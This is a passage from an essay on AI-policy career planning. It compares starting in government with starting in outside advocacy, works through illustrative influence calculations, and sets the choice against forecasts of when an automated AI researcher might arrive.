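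### Starting on one route and switching later

The comparison so far covers only people who choose one route and keep to it. But much of the delay in joining government is waiting for a vacancy, an interview or a security clearance, and applicants can work outside in the meantime. Someone who does this for two years and then enters government has a total of 3.6 after 4.5 years, compared with 2.4 for either route alone. If the application fails, they still have the outside job. Working outside while waiting removes most of the dilemma for experienced applicants, but it doesn't help someone who has to spend those years in junior government jobs to become a credible candidate.

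However, the outside job can affect the application. 80,000 Hours warns that government employers will look closely at an applicant's social media, and a year of attacking one party will make it hard to work for that party. An applicant who wants to keep both routes open is safer doing nonpartisan research or advocacy with allies on both sides.

80,000 Hours also says that people typically find it easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round. It gives no figures, but this is plausible because former officials keep their contacts and knowledge of procedure, while advocates who want a government job face slow hiring. Think tank researchers are a partial exception, since new administrations often recruit them. Moving from government into advocacy also has limits, as federal law makes senior congressional staff wait a year after leaving before they can lobby their former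 office.

Being able to leave for a good outside job makes a short government post much less risky. The official in the first example left after 18 months and had no influence afterwards. If they had moved straight into an average outside job, they would have ended up only 0.3 units behind someone who worked outside all along. If their experience raised their yearly influence outside from 0.6 to 0.8, they would catch up after 5.5 years. A fellow who leaves government after 18 months and does average outside work stays 0.6 units ahead.

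80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to become advocates but lack experience first spend a year preparing, for example as legislative staffers. Suppose this takes 15 months including the job search, gives them no influence during that time, and raises their later influence to 0.8. They then have more total influence than if they had started advocacy immediately only if the important decisions stay open for more than 3.5 years, past mid-2030. On a two-year timeline, they should go straight into advocacy if a group will hire them.

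Delaney, by contrast, argues that people who plan for a short timeline and turn out to be wrong have time to change plans, whereas people who plan for a long one may find out too late. This favours starting outside now, although government is relatively easy to leave, which is a reason to start there. Anyone who can apply for government posts while doing useful outside work can act on both arguments and lose little whichever forecast is right.

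By the end of 2027, that person will know whether the automated researcher arrived when Lifland and colleagues expected. If it did not, a slower government career becomes more attractive. But waiting until then to apply delays the start in government by a year, so it is better to apply now and turn down the job if the outside work has become more important.
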